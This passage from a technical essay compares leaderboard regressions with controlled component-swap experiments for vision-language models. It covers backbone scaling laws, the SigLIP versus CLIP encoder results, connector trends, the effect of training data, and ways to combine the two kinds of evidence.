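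Choosing questions that need the image makes the subtraction unnecessary. To build MMStar, Chen and colleagues started with 22,401 questions, kept the 11,607 that at most two of eight language models could answer, and had people select 1,500 of those. Average leakage among the 16 vision-language models was 1.9 points on MMStar, compared with 11.1 on SEED. But the filter used language models from early 2024, and the questions came from existing public benchmarks, so later models may have seen them.

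Fresh questions solve that problem until developers train on them, which takes longer if the questions are private. A fresh test can also be quite small. With 300 questions, each model's score has a sampling error of about 2.9 points, which would increase the 10-point scatter assumed in earlier examples only to 10.4. But the experiment with ARC and HellaSwag suggests that models prepared for a format would keep their advantage on new questions in that format.

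Separate regressions for each benchmark are most useful for diagnosis. If a backbone's coefficient is large on AI2D and small on MMStar, text-solvable questions are a likely reason. Tiong and colleagues' results support separating benchmarks by answer format as well as by subject. Their analysis identified six underlying factors, two of which distinguished written answers from multiple choice, even for versions of the same questions. The evidence comes from four early models, and the factors found in three of them fitted the fourth, BLIP-2, badly. Running many regressions also produces false positives. With seven coefficients for each of eight benchmarks, about three of the 56 would look statistically significant at the 5% level even if no component had any effect.

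Fine-tuning every entry addresses a problem that the fixes needing less compute leave in place, but the score then measures what a model can do after extra preparation, which may be less useful to someone who plans to use the model as released. Fine-tuning also excludes most closed models. If each run took up to 3 GPU-days, like Karamcheti and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs, fine-tuning 200 entries could take about 600 GPU-days, nearly twice the earlier estimate for a full crossed set of controlled swaps.

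## Where regressions and controlled swaps agree and disagree

Even with clean scores, the real test of a coefficient is whether it matches what happens when someone changes the component. Few studies allow a direct check, because the two kinds of evidence rarely measure the same component in the same units. They compare as follows:

| Component | Public entries | Controlled experiments | Direction | Are the sizes comparable? |
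| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone | Higher text scores go with higher image scores | Higher text scores go with higher image scores | Agrees | No, the text scales differ |
| Encoder (SigLIP or CLIP) | SigLIP looks less effective | SigLIP is slightly better on most tests | Conflicts | No, only the swaps are in points |
| Connector | Developers have moved away from resamplers | Differences are small or depend on resolution | Unclear | No, a trend in popularity isn't a score |
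| Amount of training data | 0.3 to 1.6 points per doubling | About 1 point per doubling | Agrees | Roughly |

### Backbone: a law fitted to controlled models

Of all the components, the backbone has the best evidence from both leaderboard regressions and controlled swaps. The regression evidence includes the line fitted to 17 leaderboard models. Li and colleagues provide the controlled evidence. They trained over 150 vision-language models on 34 backbones under one recipe, starting from the same SigLIP encoder each time. They describe the encoder as frozen, but their settings make the full model trainable in the second stage, so the encoders may have ended up slightly different.

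They wanted to predict a model's image score from its backbone's text scores, which they first reduced to a single number, S:

1. Test each backbone on text benchmarks. They began with over 200 and kept 40, after dropping non-English and redundant ones and merging related subsets.
2. Subtract each benchmark's average, so that a typical backbone scores zero.
3. Apply principal component analysis. Three weighted combinations of benchmarks account for over 95% of the variation.
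4. Combine those three numbers into S, using weights whose squares add up to 1.

The weights in step 4 are fitted so that S predicts image scores as well as possible. S is therefore not a neutral measure of text ability, and its success on backbones outside the fit is stronger evidence than its success on those inside it.

The law is:

P = A S + (B0 − Bm S) ln D + P0

P is average accuracy on 35 image benchmarks, and D is the amount of image-text training data in billions of tokens. A measures how much text ability carries over to images. B0 is the gain from extra data for a backbone with S = 0, and Bm reduces that gain for stronger backbones. P0 is a baseline, such as the score from guessing.

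Li and colleagues fitted the law separately to base models, which have only learned to continue text, and to instruction-tuned models, which have also learned to follow requests:

| Backbones | A | B0 | Bm | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.212 | 0.0160 | 0.0078 | 1.33 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.254 | 0.0149 | 0.0104 | 1.11 |

Suppose one base model has an S that is 0.1 higher than another's. After 12.5 billion tokens of training, the law predicts an advantage of 0.1 × (0.212 − 0.0078 × ln 12.5) = 0.019, or 1.9 points. After 50 billion tokens, the predicted advantage shrinks to 1.8 points.

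### How well the law predicts new backbones

The law's average error was 1.29 points across the 32 backbones in the main fit. Li and colleagues also tested it on the two versions of Qwen2.5-72B, which are much larger than any backbone in the fit. At about 12.5 billion tokens, the predictions were off by 1.92 points for the base version and 0.70 for the instruction-tuned one. The average error over all the training checkpoints was about 1.2 points.

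Leaving out the Bm term barely changed the error for backbones of up to 8 billion parameters (1.266 points instead of 1.259), but raised the error for the base 72B model from 2.06 to 2.37. Stronger backbones may well gain less from extra data, though the evidence at the 72B scale comes from two versions of one model.

The researchers also left out Qwen3, DeepSeek, Falcon3 and Gemma-2 in turn and predicted each family from the others. The predictions followed the observed scores closely, apart from a few checkpoints, and generally ranked the models within each family correctly. Predicting an unseen family is harder than predicting another model from a familiar one, and these results are good evidence that the law works across developers under this recipe.

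One of the two appendices that test simpler alternatives replaces S with either the average text score or the logarithm of parameter count, the two measures a leaderboard analyst is most likely to have. Both fitted less well than S and extrapolated worse to 72 billion parameters. The line through the 17 leaderboard models uses an average text score, so it is probably a rougher guide than a line fitted with S would be.

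The other appendix reports the fit without any text benchmark whose rank correlation with an image benchmark exceeds 0.9. Removing these benchmarks hardly changed the error in the fit (1.287 to 1.299 points), while the error on the 72B models rose from 1.225 to 1.567. The law therefore doesn't depend on a few text tests that closely track an image test.

### Why parameter count misleads across families

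Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon3-3B-Base have almost the same number of parameters, but their developers trained them on different text. When Li and colleagues turned both into vision-language models with the same recipe, the training losses followed different curves. A formula that uses only parameter count and the amount of image-text data has to predict nearly the same loss for both, whatever its constants.

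The earlier drop in loss error, from 0.0383 to 0.0087 when S replaces parameter count, was measured on only six backbones, the base models of these two families. With so few backbones, some of the improvement may come from S having adjustable weights, which parameter count lacks, so the tests on new backbones are more convincing.

Ranking models by parameter count can also put them in the wrong order. By that ranking, Falcon3-3B-Base should need larger training batches than Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but the smaller Qwen model did better with larger batches, as expected from its higher value on the law's combined scale.

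### What the backbone results have in common

The slope of the leaderboard line, 0.23, is close to the two values of A, 0.212 and 0.254, but this is a coincidence because the units differ. The slope is in image points per point on an average of eight text benchmarks. A is the change in accuracy, as a fraction, per unit of S before adjusting for the amount of data, and S runs only from about −0.37 to 0.34 for backbones of up to 8 billion parameters. The published benchmark weights don't provide a conversion, because their squares add up to about 0.08 instead of 1, probably because the table merges related subsets.

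The results agree in direction, and the controlled experiment removes the most serious objection to the leaderboard line, which is that developers with strong backbones may also have better image data and more skilled engineers. But Li and colleagues compared existing backbones, which differ in more than text ability, so the slope on S is still an association across backbones.

The weights of individual text benchmarks are even less reliable. The researchers refitted the law six times with different benchmarks or families removed. A test of Boolean expressions has the largest negative weight in the main fit, but its weight was positive in four of the six refits, so the negative weight is poor evidence that practising this skill harms a future vision-language model. A word-sorting test had a negative weight in the main fit but a positive one in five refits. Overall, 31 of the 40 benchmarks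 kept the same sign in at least five refits. Predictors in a regression can still be collinear even when the models were trained under controlled conditions.

Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, found an effect in the same direction with a different kind of experiment. They froze a DINOv2 image encoder and a language model and trained only a linear map from the language model's vectors to the encoder's. They trained the map on some image classes and tested it on others, with the system choosing the class whose description was closest to the image. Accuracy on the unseen classes correlated at 0.768 with the language models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and one of the eight text benchmarks behind the leaderboard line.

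Nobody can answer this kind of test from the question alone, so text-solvable questions don't explain the correlation. But the system picks a label instead of writing an answer, so the result doesn't show how many leaderboard points a better backbone would add.

A better text model isn't a better backbone in every swap, either, as Karamcheti and colleagues' comparison of Llama-2 and Mistral showed.

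### Encoder: why SigLIP looks weak in one analysis

Zhao and colleagues analyzed fitted vectors and found that CLIP and DINO helped on a few datasets, while SigLIP seemed less effective. In controlled swaps, SigLIP was slightly better than CLIP on most tests, and DINOv2 alone was much worse than either. The conflict might come from the choice of benchmarks, the coding of the encoders, or the age of the models.

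The choice of benchmarks probably matters most for SigLIP. The table below uses the full results from Yang and colleagues to show the gain from replacing CLIP ViT-L/14 with SigLIP2 So400m/14 at 224 pixels, averaged over their three language models. The last column gives the number of Zhao and colleagues' 176 datasets that come from the same benchmark:

| Benchmark | Gain from SigLIP2 (points) | Datasets in the 176 |
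| --- | --- | --- |
| TextVQA | +6.4 | 0 |
| VQAv2 | +5.0 | 1 (an earlier version) |
| GQA | +3.3 | 1 |
| Flickr30k captions | +3.2 | 1 |
| COCO captions | +2.7 | 0 |
| DocVQA | +1.8 | 0 |
| POPE | +1.7 | 3 |
| MMMU | +0.9 | 30 |
| ScienceQA | +0.2 | 25 |
| ChartQA | +0.1 | 0 |
| MMBench | −0.1 | 40 (English and Chinese) |

SigLIP2's largest gain is on TextVQA, which isn't in Zhao and colleagues' collection, and 95 of the collection's datasets come from three benchmarks on which SigLIP2 gains less than a point. Its average gain is 2.3 points if each benchmark counts equally, but about 0.4 if benchmarks are weighted by their number of datasets in the last column. An encoder can therefore be clearly better on one set of tests and barely distinguishable on another. The comparison is only suggestive, because SigLIP2 is a newer version of the encoder that Zhao and colleagues' models use, and So400m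 is also larger than the CLIP encoder.

The choice of benchmarks explains less of the result for DINO. In the same swaps, DINOv2 ViT-L/14 averages 4.7 points below CLIP on MMMU, MMBench, ScienceQA and POPE, and 8.5 points below on the other seven benchmarks. Using fewer reading tests would narrow the gap but not reverse it.

The coding of encoders better explains the disagreement over DINO. Only one of Zhao and colleagues' models uses DINOv2 alone, while 19 combine it with other encoders. If each encoder in a combination gets its own term, the DINO term mainly measures the effect of adding DINOv2 to another encoder. Karamcheti and colleagues found that adding it to SigLIP made models much better at locating objects, even though DINOv2 did badly by itself. The positive regression estimate for DINO and the poor result from replacing CLIP with DINOv2 could therefore both be correct.

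The wrong labels on the two DeepSeek models are unlikely to be the cause, because those models weren't among the original 108. Model age doesn't explain much either. All the models that use SigLIP alone belong to the Prismatic family, so the family term should absorb most of the difference between them and older models.

One could test these explanations with Zhao and colleagues' own data. Judging by the model names, 12 of the 13 SigLIP models have a CLIP counterpart with the same backbone and recipe, though often at a slightly different resolution. Subtracting the scores within each pair on each dataset would estimate SigLIP's effect much more directly than the fitted vectors do.

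### Connector: popularity and performance

Early models such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP used a Q-Former, a type of resampler. According to Li and colleagues, the mainstream approach is to project the visual vectors into the backbone's input, as Qwen3-VL and Seed1.5-VL do. A reader might conclude that developers dropped query-based connectors like the Q-Former because these connectors lowered scores.

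Controlled experiments give only weak support for this. Dai and colleagues found both cross-attention and MLP designs competitive but didn't test a Q-Former. *To Preserve or To Compress* reports that how well compressing connectors performed relative to non-compressing ones depended on resolution.

A connector's popularity can change greatly even if the choice of connector has little effect on performance. If two connectors perform equally well, developers have good reason to choose the simpler one, and others may copy a successful model's connector along with the rest of its recipe. It would also be difficult to separate the effect of the connector from that of the release date by regression, because few recent models use a Q-Former. A more useful experiment would train both types under a current recipe, at several resolutions, and report the number of vectors each passes to the backbone.

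### Training data: amount and source

The controlled law gives a direct estimate of the effect of doubling the training data, which is about 1.1 points for base models and 1.0 for instruction-tuned ones, averaged over the backbones in each group. Both figures fall between the 0.3 and 1.6 points implied by Hua and colleagues' two pairs of public models.

Li and colleagues also fitted the law to four groups of benchmarks. A doubling adds about 1.8 points on documents, 1.2 on science and mathematics, 1.0 on general questions about images, and 0.5 on a group that includes tests of hallucination and instruction-following. The gain therefore differs more than threefold between kinds of test, which a single value of b4 for the leaderboard average does not show.

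The comparison with public models isn't exact. The controlled experiment varies the amount of data by measuring one training run at successive points, whereas public models trained on more data are separate models. Developers of public models also usually report the number of examples instead of tokens, and doubling the examples doubles the tokens only if the examples are of similar length.

Neither estimate accounts for the source of the data. In Wiedmann and colleagues' comparison of four open collections, FineVision led the others by at least 5 points. At 1.1 points per doubling, a 5-point lead would require about 23 times as much data. The collections differ in size by much less than that, so size can't explain the whole lead. A controlled swap can compare named collections like these, but a regression can do so only if enough developers say which ones they used, and most don't.

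### What a disagreement proves

A coefficient and a swap can differ even when both analyses are correct, because they estimate different quantities:

coefficient = average effect over public recipes + bias + chance error

swap result = effect under one recipe + chance error

When a regression and a controlled swap give different estimates, chance error is the first explanation to rule out. In the earlier example, the SigLIP coefficient was 2.4 with a standard error of 1.1. If a single swap gives 1.0 with a standard error of 1.4, the difference is 1.4 with a standard error of about 1.8, so chance could easily explain it.

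If the difference is too large to be chance, the component's effect may depend on the recipe. In Li and colleagues' fitted curves for Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the instruction-tuned version starts ahead, but the base version gains more from each doubling of the data, and the curves cross at about 85 billion tokens. Replacing the instruction-tuned version with the base version would lose about 1.2 points at 20 billion tokens but gain about 0.7 at 200 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the study's batch-size experiments stopped at around 50 billion tokens. Still, a swap at 20 billion tokens could disagree with a regression on public models that had mostly trained for longer, even if both were correct.

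Researchers can repeat the swap under several recipes that resemble those of public models to test whether the disagreement comes from the choice of recipe or from bias. If the average result moves towards the regression coefficient, the first swap was probably unrepresentative. If it stays near 1.0, omitted variables or selective reporting are more likely explanations. Analysts who can't train models can refit the regression using only entries with recipes similar to the swap's, though few may remain.

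Agreement between regressions and controlled swaps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated estimates have the same sign half the time by chance. And since many public developers and researchers have followed LLaVA's recipe, a component that happens to suit that recipe could look good under both methods.

A controlled swap is the better guide for a builder whose recipe is close to the one used in the swap. If the builder's recipe is very different, a regression coefficient estimated from many developers' models might be more accurate, but only if its bias is small, which can't be determined from the regression output.

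### Adding controlled models to the regression

Controlled swaps can supply a measure of that bias. The combined approach has five steps:

1. Test the controlled models with the same toolkit as the public entries, and add them to the regression as extra rows with an indicator for each recipe.
2. Set aside all the models from some of the experiments.
3. Fit the regression to the remaining rows.
4. Use the coefficients to predict the difference in score for each swap in the experiments that were set aside.
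5. Compare the errors with those from predicting no difference at all.

Step 2 sets aside whole experiments because results from other models in the same experiment would partly reveal the held-out result. The held-out swaps should also be varied. Yang and colleagues found that existing measures for ranking encoders by their match with a language model predicted scores fairly well in a moderately sized pool of encoders, but much less well after they added more diverse ones.

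Step 4 is to predict differences because accurate predicted scores don't guarantee accurate differences. The law's errors for the two Qwen2.5-72B models are only 1.92 and 0.70 points, but the predicted effect of swapping one for the other would be off by 1.2 points if both errors were in the same direction, and by 2.6 if they were in opposite directions. A real difference between the two versions could easily be smaller than that.

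The baseline in step 5, predicting no difference, is hard to beat. Suppose three held-out swaps from CLIP to SigLIP gain 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 points. A regression coefficient of 2.4 points has the right sign, but its root mean squared error is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the baseline, so a builder would do better to ignore the coefficient.

If the coefficients pass this test, an analyst can combine them with swap results by weighting each estimate:

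weight = 1 / (standard error² + typical bias²)

Suppose a set of controlled swaps estimates a component's effect at 1.0 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and the regression on public scores gives 2.4. If the analyst assumes that neither estimate is biased, the public coefficient gets 29% of the weight and the combined estimate is 1.4. If held-out swaps show that public coefficients are typically off by 3 points, the public coefficient's weight falls to 5% and the combined estimate is 1.1. Public entries still contribute after this adjustment, but they can no longer outweigh better evidence just by being more numerous.

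Three studies contain parts of such a trial. Zhao and colleagues have public and controlled models in one dataset, but they hid individual scores instead of whole swaps, so their method could predict a hidden score from the same model's other results. Li and colleagues predicted results for backbones left out of the fit, but every model in the fit used their own recipe. Liu and colleagues came closest to the full trial. They fitted a regression to public language models, then trained new models to test two of its findings. But their models process only text, and they tested the mix of training data rather than the components of a vision-language model.

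Training a large set of controlled models from scratch takes a lot of computing time. Li and colleagues' experiments used 25,000 GPU-days on H800 processors, or up to about 170 per model. A first trial could use existing models instead. Li and colleagues have published their model weights, and Yang and colleagues say they are releasing theirs. Zhao and colleagues needed 24 minutes on one A100 processor to test a 7-billion-parameter model on MMBench. At that rate, running Yang and colleagues' 210 models on the OpenVLM board's eight benchmarks would take about 28 GPU-days, and probably less because the models are smaller. Researchers could use these models to test the encoder and backbone coefficients, but the models all have MLP connectors and the same training data, so testing the connector and data coefficients would require swaps from other experiments.
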